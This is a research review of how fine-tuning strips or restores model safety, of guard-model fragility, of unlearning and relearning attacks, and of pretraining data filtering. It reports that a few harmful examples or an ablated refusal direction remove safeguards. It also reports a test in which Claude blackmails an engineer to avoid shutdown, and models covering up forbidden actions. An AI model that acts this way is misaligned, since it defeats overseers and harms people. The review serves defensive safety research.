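Fine-tuning can damage this part cheaply. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) recount in *Safety at One Shot* that Qi and colleagues compromised a GPT model with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning can also damage it by accident. Llama-3.1 8B originally went along with 1.5% of harmful requests. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on three harmless datasets, and the figure rose to 7.6% with school arithmetic, 18.5% with database queries and 30.9% with dialogue summaries. With 100 harmful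 examples mixed in, it exceeded 93% for all three tasks.

Qi and colleagues later traced some of this fragility to the first few tokens of an answer, where safety training has most of its effect. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model tends to continue with whichever it began, refusal or agreement. Fine-tuning that alters only the opening can therefore change the whole answer. Qi and colleagues proposed restricting how much fine-tuning may change those first tokens. When Zhang, He and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 7B, the model complied with 3.3% of harmful requests after training on database queries, compared with 15.4% without the restriction.

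### Restoring safety with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues also asked how much training it takes to repair models that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe. They trained these models further on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
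|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three ended up somewhat safer than they started, although Mistral and Qwen had not been especially safe to begin with. The repair hardly affected the skills models had gained from fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had gone from 0% to 12.4% after training on database queries and returned to 0% after a repair that used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

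The effect depended on which safety example was used. In a version of Llama-2 7B that complied with 95.2% of harmful requests, each of three general refusals reduced compliance to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4% and one about financial advice to 15.2%. Adding more safety examples helped little, and the models began to lose their new skills.

To explain why so little training is enough, the paper examines the *gradient*, the set of changes to the weights that training on an example calls for. A singular value decomposition splits the gradient for each weight matrix into independent components, and a component's singular value σᵢ gives its size. The share of the gradient in the largest k components is

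(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all the σᵢ²)

If the singular values were 10, 3 and 1, the first component would account for 10²/(10² + 3² + 1²), or 91%. For a safety example, the 20 largest components accounted for 86% of the gradient in Llama-2 7B and 95% in Qwen, though the gradient of a weight matrix in these models can have thousands of components. Editing the weights along 20 components restored the earlier level of safety, and Zhang, He and colleagues put the "intrinsic dimension" of safety below 20.

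Some of this concentration is automatic. Each token of an example adds at most one component to a matrix's gradient, so a short example can't produce many components. The successful repair is better evidence because it shows that a change in a few dimensions can restore refusal.

The paper also derives how long the repair should take. If the loss (the error that training reduces) curves sharply in only r directions, and some standard conditions hold, the number of training steps needed grows with r and does not depend on the number of weights. The assumption that r is low comes from the measurements, so the theorem does not independently confirm it. But the prediction held in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, which all recovered within ten passes over the example.

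The harmful fine-tuning seems to have covered up refusal, much as safety training covers up harmful tendencies. If it had eliminated refusal, training on a single answer about computer security probably would not have restored it for hundreds of requests on other subjects. A strict relearning test would also train a model that had never learned to refuse on the same example, to see whether it picked up refusal just as fast.

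The quick repair helps companies that offer fine-tuning, because they can apply the repair to a customer's model before deploying it. It doesn't stop anyone who has the weights, because they can skip or undo the repair.

### Fine-tuning a safety classifier

Many AI systems use a *guard model* to screen requests before they reach the main model. Companies sometimes fine-tune these guard models for a particular field, such as medicine. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of fine-tuning by training three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from a general instruction dataset. "Safety geometry" is their term for the way a model's activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They also tried a protective method that penalizes movement along the directions that separate the two.

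| Guard model | Explicit refusals: original → fine-tuned → fine-tuned with protection | Distance between average harmful and harmless activations: same order |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B (IBM) | 85% → 0% → 75% | 12.19 → 0.00 → 11.36 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B (Meta) | 5% → 15% → 25% | 12.34 → 9.97 → 11.25 |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% → 5% → 20% | 11.03 → 7.94 → 8.64 |

Only Granite Guardian collapsed completely. Hossain and colleagues note that its score fell by 85 points, while Qi and colleagues found drops of up to about 55 points in general-purpose models after harmless fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues propose that guard models concentrate safety in a few directions, which makes them efficient but brittle.

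This is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian gave incoherent output on every test prompt, so the training may have damaged the model generally rather than its safety specifically. LlamaGuard-3 refused more often after fine-tuning even though its geometry had weakened. The refusal rates also come from a keyword search of responses to only 20 prompts. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, which suggests that the keyword search was a poor measure for that model.

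A larger test of WildGuard, with another model as judge, gives stronger evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety and that the protective method prevents this. Fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 9.2% to 17.1%. With the protective method, the rate was 3.6%, lower than in the original model.

### Protecting the safety directions

Knowing which directions carry safety helps attackers remove it but can also help developers preserve it. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces *GuardSpace*, which sets a hard constraint on fine-tuning, whereas the guard-model method uses a penalty.

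GuardSpace builds on a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. GuardSpace inserts another matrix, P, between the correction and the input:

(W′ + BAP)x

Here W′ is W minus the starting value of BAP, so the model's behavior is unchanged when fine-tuning begins. To construct P, the developer runs several hundred harmful prompts through the safe model and records the inputs X that each layer receives. The matrix C = XXᵀ summarizes which directions these inputs use. P deletes those directions and keeps the others, so PX = 0. The correction BAP therefore adds nothing on the recorded prompts, however fine-tuning changes A and B.

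Suppose a layer's inputs have two coordinates and harmful prompts use only the first, as in (3, 0). For one of the layer's outputs, fine-tuning learns the correction (2, 5). Without P, this would change the output on the harmful prompt by 2 × 3 + 5 × 0 = 6. P sets the first coordinate to zero, so the change is 0. On an ordinary input of (1, 2), the correction adds 10 instead of 12, so the model loses a little of what it could have learned. But if a new kind of harmful prompt produces (3, 0.5), the output changes by 2.5. The protection therefore depends on how well the sample of harmful prompts used to build P represents new ones. In the experiments, the model gave harmful answers to 24.8% of test prompts when the developers built P from 120 prompts, and to 4% to 6% when they used more than about 220.

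GuardSpace also restricts which of the original weights can change. It decomposes the product WC, whose largest components are the parts of W that respond most to harmful prompts. It freezes those components and starts the correction from the smallest ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on three tasks, with unsafe examples mixed into the data. Ordinary LoRA raised the average rate of harmful answers from 2.4% to 40.5%. The best earlier defence held it to 8.1%, and a newer one, GuardSpace, kept it at 2.4%. Average accuracy on the tasks was 69.8% with GuardSpace and 67.5% with ordinary LoRA. Even when a fifth of the data for the arithmetic task was unsafe, the rate of harmful answers was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 60.0% with ordinary LoRA.

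The results were less favourable for Gemma-2 9B, which was already good at arithmetic. Its accuracy fell from 77.2% to 70.2% with GuardSpace. An older defence kept accuracy at 77.0%, but 6.0% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 2.8% with GuardSpace.

Nearly all of the protection came from P. On the arithmetic task, Llama-2 gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time with both parts of GuardSpace, 5.2% with P alone and 52.0% without P. Freezing the safety-relevant weights did very little by itself because changes to the other weights could still alter a layer's output on harmful prompts. Similarly, DPO bypassed GPT-2's toxic neurons by changing the computation around them while leaving the neurons themselves untouched.

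GuardSpace, like the one-example repair, helps only where a company controls the fine-tuning. It also preserves the original model's behaviour on harmful prompts, whatever causes it, so any harmful tendencies that safety training had only covered remain.

### Does teaching the reasons go deeper?

Most of the training described so far taught models which responses to give. Anthropic has also tried to teach its Claude models why some responses are better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting on its own does something seriously wrong to reach a goal. In one test, a model in a fictional scenario can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

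Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they replaced the responses with ones that reasoned openly about ethics, and to about 1% when they also used nearly three times as much data. But the models trained this way did not improve on broader audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

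In another dataset, the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so the model never faces the dilemma itself. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the original tests with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on the audits. The quality of the explanations was essential. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

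They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. But that stage was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was a much easier test than fine-tuning on unrelated or harmful data.

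Some findings still suggest that safety training only covered harmful tendencies, and did so incompletely. The earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and Kutasov and colleagues believe that when the model had tools and was placed in a dramatic plot, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, it misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude thought, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 still did so.

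What a model learned before fine-tuning also affects what fine-tuning teaches it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. Training at this earlier stage may therefore have a broader effect than adding more examples of good behaviour at the end. But these are all measurements of behaviour, so they cannot rule out that harmful tendencies were only suppressed.

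Alignment training can carry over to new situations when the problem is already well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

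The ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents knew what to train against and could measure their progress. Developers have no benchmark for situations that nobody has thought to test. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey argues that developers increasingly need to examine models' internals to anticipate how training will shape their alignment, and warns that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

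## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only make it harder to reach?

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, whereas safety training mostly changes what the model is inclined to do. If unlearning succeeded, removing the model's refusals would not bring the knowledge back.

Unlearning methods use two collections of examples. The *forget set* stands for what the model should lose, and the *retain set* for what it should keep. Most methods minimize

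(forget loss) + α × (retain loss)

where a larger α gives the model's other abilities more protection. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### What each method trains a model to do

Ordinary training raises p(y | x), the probability that the model gives to the correct text y after a prompt x. *Gradient ascent* does the reverse on the forget set by minimizing

average of log p(y | x)

The logarithm has no lowest value. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers it by as much as cutting the probability from 0.01% to 0.0001%, so the training never finishes and goes on damaging the model. In tests by Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget set from 76% to 0%, but it also reduced accuracy on the retain set from 60.1% to 0%. *Gradient difference* adds a retain loss as a counterweight. *Negative preference optimization*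 (NPO) puts a floor under the forget loss, which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, write as

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

p₀ is the probability before unlearning, and β controls how smoothly the loss levels off. Once p is a small fraction of p₀, the logarithm is close to log 1 = 0, and further training reduces the loss very little. Both formulas depend only on the model's output, so any change to the weights that makes the correct answer unlikely will satisfy them, including one that leaves the fact in the model and only prevents it from reaching the output.

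Another family pushes the model's predictions towards *uniform*, where every token is equally likely. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, use this loss for each token:

max(0, τ log V − H), where H = −Σ p log p

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. H is the entropy of the prediction, which is 0 when the model is certain and log V when the prediction is uniform. With τ set to 0.7, the loss is zero once entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, which can happen while the correct answer is still the most likely. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens the threshold is 0.97, and the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.09. In practice the training went much further, and a small Llama model ended up giving the forgotten answers an average probability below 2%. But a model can be very uncertain in its output and still have the fact in its weights.

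*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations instead of outputs. It minimizes

‖h(x_f) − c u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The vector u is a random direction and c sets its length. On forget text, the layer learns to produce roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the question, which leaves later layers with little to work from. On retain text it should behave as before. Nothing in the formula requires any change to the weights that store the facts, which may be in other layers.

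RMU's random direction has to stay the same throughout training. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tested a close variant of RMU on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity on which guessing scores about 25%. A fixed random direction reduced a 7-billion-weight model's score from 54.4% to 26.5%. When they drew a new direction at every step, the pushes in different directions largely cancelled out, and the score fell only to 53.1%.

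### Recovering facts that nobody taught again

If testers fine-tune an unlearned model on the facts it should have lost, and it then answers correctly, the training may have uncovered knowledge the model still had or taught it the facts again. Two 2024 studies, by Hu et al. and Łucki et al., found that small amounts of fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge. Keeping the amount small limits how much the training can teach, but also weakens the attack.

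Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that have no bearing on one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then divided these facts at random into two groups, T and V, fine-tuned the unlearned model on T and tested it on V.

Suppose V includes the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. The dates in T don't help the model choose between 1948 and 1949. If, after training on T, the model gets far more of V right than it would by guessing, the information must have come from its weights. Training on T can bring it out because unlearning treated both groups alike, so whatever keeps the model from stating the facts in T probably also keeps it from stating those in V.

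The paper gives a formal definition of removal. An unlearning process U removes the answer Y from the weights θ only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When I is zero, the final weights would have been the same if the organization had been founded in 1949, apart from chance variation in training.

Deeb and Roger used invented names with random birth years to check that T was uninformative about V. They took a model that had never seen any of this data and trained it on T. It then scored at most 31.2% on V, which is not much better than guessing.

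Deeb and Roger's main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of knowledge from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping questions removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and training on random wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, tested them as multiple-choice questions, and limited unlearning so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

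RMU and gradient difference substantially reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers reduced it less. For every method and all three kinds of knowledge, fine-tuning the unlearned models on 628 facts restored accuracy on the 157 held-out facts to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

The figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, 88% of that would be 52.8%, or about four fifths of its margin over guessing. Even so, most of the "removed" knowledge had remained in the model.

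Deeb and Roger tried much stronger unlearning with RMU on the historical dates, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Fine-tuning on T still brought back most of the held-out dates, which suggests that the need to preserve the model was not the main limit on what the methods removed.

The results were different for knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning. After Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then unlearned them, training on T recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy for gradient difference and for wrong answers, but a large share for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning had stored the birthdays only superficially, so unlearning could easily reverse it. Many of the later studies also use invented facts, and a method that does well on those may do much worse on what a model learned in pretraining.

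They also checked that the test detects hidden knowledge when it is certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the stored facts intact. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining soon raised it to 83%.

### Unlearning that works like steering

RMU uses a random direction because it is only meant to make the activations useless. Dang and colleagues tested directions that represent something, such as truthfulness or refusal. They trained models to produce, on forget text, the activations that steering along such a direction or ablating it would have produced, which builds the effect into the weights.

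Dang and colleagues used forget sets on biology and cybersecurity, and then measured the models' behaviour on quite different material.

| Direction used in unlearning | Behaviour measured | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, added (Llama-3 8B) | Refuses harmless requests | 3.8% | 100.0% | 4.8% |
| Refusal, ablated (Llama-3 8B) | Refuses harmful requests | 98.1% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
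| Positive sentiment, added (Zephyr 7B) | Labels negative sentences positive | 13.3% | 44.9% | 16.8% |
| Country to capital, added (Mistral 7B) | Names the capital without instructions | 11.9% | 70.4% | 7.7% |

The models also lost much of their hazardous knowledge. Adding the refusal direction lowered Llama-3's score on WMDP, a test of such knowledge, from 58.7% to 31.8%, and ablating it instead lowered the score to 38.4%. Intervening with a truthfulness direction lowered Mistral 7B's WMDP score to chance level but raised its scores on a test of common misconceptions.

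A random direction usually has little effect on other behaviour because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any particular concept's direction. Dang and colleagues prove that the overlap stays below ε with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) in d dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the overlap is below 0.05 is about 99%. Other behaviour can still change, however. After unlearning with a random direction, Mistral 7B failed to give either sentiment label to 93.2% of positive sentences.

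Steering an unmodified model along the truthfulness direction also changed its truthfulness, but did not make it forget selectively. Its scores on WMDP and on general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together. Training evidently ties the effect to hazardous subjects, though in these models there were also side effects well beyond those subjects.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may be "superficial masking", and the results fit that description. They also show that whoever unlearns knowledge from a model can change its safeguards at the same time. A company that receives an unlearned model from someone else has reason to test its refusals separately, because a lower WMDP score would not show that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Dang and colleagues recommend documenting and reviewing the target direction along with the forget and retain sets.

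### Collapse can look like robustness

If relearning does not restore a model's knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may have stopped working. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared 12 unlearning methods and put 11 of the resulting versions of Llama-3.1 8B through the same relearning attack on WMDP. The outcomes fell into three groups.

| Effect of unlearning | Methods | WMDP accuracy regained by relearning |
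|---|---|---|
| Almost no change to the model | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Hazardous knowledge reduced, general text largely unaffected | 5, including RMU and NPO | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| General collapse | 3, including gradient ascent and gradient difference | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

A method that did nothing and a method that ruined the model both look highly resistant if you read only the last column. The ruined models' perplexity on ordinary text was a hundred to a thousand times higher than the original model's.

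RMU regained 27.4 points and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30.2, which is probably nearly everything they had lost. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 55% in relative terms, to the level of random guessing, which puts the original score at around 56%. RMU's 48% relative drop would then be about 27 points. Some other methods recovered less partly because they had removed less. Direct preference optimization, for instance, had lowered accuracy by only 9% in relative terms.

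Ataee and Triantafillou also examined whether unlearning affected only its target. They measured how sensitive the model's loss was to each weight, using the average squared gradient, before and after unlearning. With RMU, the sensitivities shifted by 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.24% on general text. RMU was the only one of the 12 methods that had a clearly larger effect on hazardous text than on related harmless text in this model. The model's accuracy on virology, college biology and computer security questions, which tested knowledge it should have kept, still fell by a relative 28%. So even the best-targeted method removed access to related harmless knowledge as well as hazardous knowledge.

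Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) suggested that an unlearned model resists relearning better the further its weights have moved from their original values. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out that adding random noise also moves the weights a long way, so a model ruined by noise would count as a success by that measure.

They argue that the position of the changes matters more than their size. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, training changes each weight in proportion to the input it receives. If ordinary text leaves an input near zero, then fine-tuning on ordinary text can hardly affect the weights attached to it, and a deletion made there will last. Their score compares D, the squared changes that unlearning made to the weights, with F and R, the importance of each weight for forget and retain text:

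score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine score is high when the changes fall on the important weights. Among 30 working models, those with higher scores tended to show less recovery. The rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own unlearning method, the score's correlation barely changed (−0.74), but the correlation for distance weakened to −0.10.

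### A test with a proper comparison model

One unlearning method deletes the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark built around 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the authors' biographies and then unlearn some of them. Because the facts are invented, a second copy fine-tuned only on the remaining authors never learns the forgotten ones. It therefore serves as a true comparison model, which is rarely practical to build for knowledge from pretraining.

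The table gives results for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. *Extraction strength* is high when the model can reproduce the rest of an answer from a short opening. Utility measures performance on everything the model should have kept.

| Model | Utility after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After fine-tuning on the retain set | After fine-tuning on the forget set | After fine-tuning on both |
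|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Deletion of forget-critical weights | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 |

After RMU, fine-tuning the model on authors it was meant to remember quadrupled the extraction strength for those it was meant to forget. The fine-tuning data contained none of the forgotten facts, so the model must still have held them. The same fine-tuning restored the model ruined by gradient ascent to a utility of 0.598 and brought back much of the forgotten material, so the collapse had hidden that knowledge along with the model's other abilities. Longer fine-tuning might likewise have recovered more from the collapsed models in Ataee and Triantafillou's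 comparison.

Under all three kinds of fine-tuning, deleting the forget-critical weights brought the model close to the one that was never trained on the authors. This came closest to elimination of anything in the table, but it reduced the model's utility by about a third. A milder version kept utility at 0.494, but extraction strength reached 0.201 after fine-tuning on both sets.

The method removed much less of what a model had learned in pretraining. In a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, deletion lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and fine-tuning on the retain set did not raise it again. RMU lowered the score to 47.9%, but fine-tuning brought it back up to 55.2%. The deletion seems to have lasted, but the model kept more than half of its advantage over random guessing, and its MMLU score fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

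### Which methods resist longer

Singh and colleagues report some of the best resistance so far, and they tested it on knowledge from pretraining. Their method, *JensUn*, trains the model to answer questions in the forget set with "No idea". It measures the gap between the model's prediction P and the target Q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

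KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JensUn uses the same divergence on the retain set to keep the model's predictions close to its original ones.

The choice between KL and JSD matters most at the start of training, when the model gives "No idea" almost no probability. If the probability of the target token is 0.001, the size of the gradient is about 2 for KL, close to its maximum, and about 0.007 for JSD. Unlearning with KL therefore starts with large updates that harm the model, while JSD starts with small ones and can run for longer.

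Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five less prominent historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every one of many paraphrases, with and without other questions placed in front. A model trained with the unlearning method RMU scored 43 points higher under this standard than when asked each question once. Under the same standard, another method, JensUn, reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 76% to 0%, and the model still answered general requests almost as well as the original.

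They then fine-tuned the models on unrelated facts or on the retain set.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on unrelated facts | After fine-tuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, longer unlearning | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU, longer unlearning | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, standard unlearning | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, longer unlearning | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The two JensUn models were almost indistinguishable before the attack, yet one recovered 23% of the answers and the other 3%. Testing only their outputs probably would not have predicted this difference.

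The strongest attack resembled the one by Deeb and Roger. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a JensUn model on the forgotten facts about two of the five subjects and asked it about the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly at first and 9 of 60 after five times as much training. The original model's overall accuracy suggests it would have answered about 45 correctly. Most of the knowledge did not return, a much better result than Deeb and Roger found for older methods. But the answers were specific names, dates and places that the fine-tuning had not supplied, so the nine correct ones suggest some knowledge had survived. Reducing the precision of the weights, which had restored unlearned knowledge in earlier methods, recovered nothing from JensUn.

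The two attacks also differed in a way that may have favoured JensUn. Deeb and Roger divided similar facts at random, while Singh and colleagues held out whole subjects. Training on facts about Krakatoa might do less to unblock facts about Salem than training on other facts about Salem would. In a smaller test within the Salem questions, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned on up to half of the 20 questions and recovered at most one of the others. This result is encouraging, but 10 to 18 held-out questions are too few to be conclusive.

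Choi and colleagues kept the existing objectives and changed how training updates the weights. Usual methods adjust each weight separately. *Spectral unlearning* takes the singular value decomposition, U Σ Vᵀ, of the gradient for a whole weight matrix. It leaves out Σ, the sizes of the components, and updates the matrix by

W ← W − η U Vᵀ

where η is the step size. Weak components therefore count as much as strong ones.

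Choi and colleagues made models unlearn a tenth of the TOFU data, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of that portion. The spectral versions of gradient difference, NPO and RMU all ended with lower extraction strength than the usual versions, and spectral NPO stayed close to a model that had never seen the data. They think that, at least for RMU, this may be because spectral updates move the activations on the unlearned text further from where they began, so fine-tuning has more to undo. The evidence is narrower than for JensUn because it comes from only one kind of attack and only invented facts, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

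The unlearning method BLADE gave the best overall results on most of its benchmarks and withstood rephrased questions, jailbreak prompts and attempts to infer what had been in its training data. But Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that it is susceptible to fine-tuning on the forgotten data. They suspect that training stops as soon as traces of that data disappear from the model's output, which leaves no margin of safety.

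### What a relearning test can prove

If fine-tuning an unlearned model brings back facts that the fine-tuning data neither contained nor implied, those facts must still have been in the weights. On that evidence, RMU and gradient difference mostly suppress what a model learned in pretraining. The longer version of JensUn leaves much less knowledge to recover, and a few results on invented authors are close to those of a model that never learned about them.

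If no facts return, testers need to check three more things before concluding that the knowledge is gone: that unlearning changed the model, that the model still works, and that other kinds of fine-tuning also fail to recover the facts. Deeb and Roger note that their test would give the wrong result if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network. Recovering the facts in T would then not recover those in V, and the model would pass even though it still held all the facts. They found no sign that current methods do this, but future methods trained to pass the test might.

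Their design has another limit that matters for dangerous capabilities, because it relies on facts that are independent of one another, and a skill such as programming does not divide into such facts. Training a model on half of a skill improves the other half even if the model never had the skill, so a good score on the held-out half would not show whether unlearning had hidden the skill or the model had learned it afresh. Testers then have to compare how quickly the unlearned model and a model that never had the skill acquire it.

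## Can a capability be eliminated, and what does that cost?

Unlearning is difficult partly because a trained model has stored the unwanted knowledge among billions of weights, and nobody knows exactly where. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the relevant text out of the training data, so that the model never acquires the capability, or by training a new network to copy only the wanted behaviour of an existing model. Both options require training a network from scratch or nearly from scratch.

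### Never teaching it

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for all but one model, then tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for keywords from a list that another language model drew up from about 24,000 specialist documents. Documents with fewer than two of these keywords, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developer discards those above a threshold. The classifier learned from about 198,000 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

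For their strictest model, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document flagged by keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase on higher-quality text. For a milder version, they used the classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and kept nearly half of them, which lowered the share discarded in that phase to 4.96%.

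Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measures the probability a model assigns to each answer when it can't compare the options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

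### Filtering compared with circuit breaking

The main competing method in these experiments was *circuit breaking*, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 as a defence for models that have already been trained. It adds small trainable corrections at several layers. These are trained to leave activations unchanged on harmless text and to turn each activation perpendicular to the original on harmful text. If a harmful passage originally produced the activation (3, 0), the corrected model might produce (0, 3). The component along the old direction is then zero, so later layers can no longer use it.

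Before any tampering, the two defences performed about equally. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the version without visible options. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models' scores stayed the same, but circuit breaking soon stopped working because, like RMU, it had only suppressed the knowledge.

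The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best defences applied after training.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked better than either alone against some attacks, such as putting worked examples in the prompt. Teaching the model falsehoods did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the specialist documents with incorrect facts and mixed the rewritten versions into the final training phase, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

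### How much 10,000 steps is worth

Even a perfectly filtered model can learn the subject later, so its safety depends on how much it costs to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 of computing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, needed about 20,000 hours on a specialized chip to train a model of the same size, which would cost about $80,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. An attacker who already has suitable data could reverse the filtering for roughly a thousandth of what the model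 cost to train.

The data may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. The team expects a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Nobody has yet measured how the quality of such data affects the attack.

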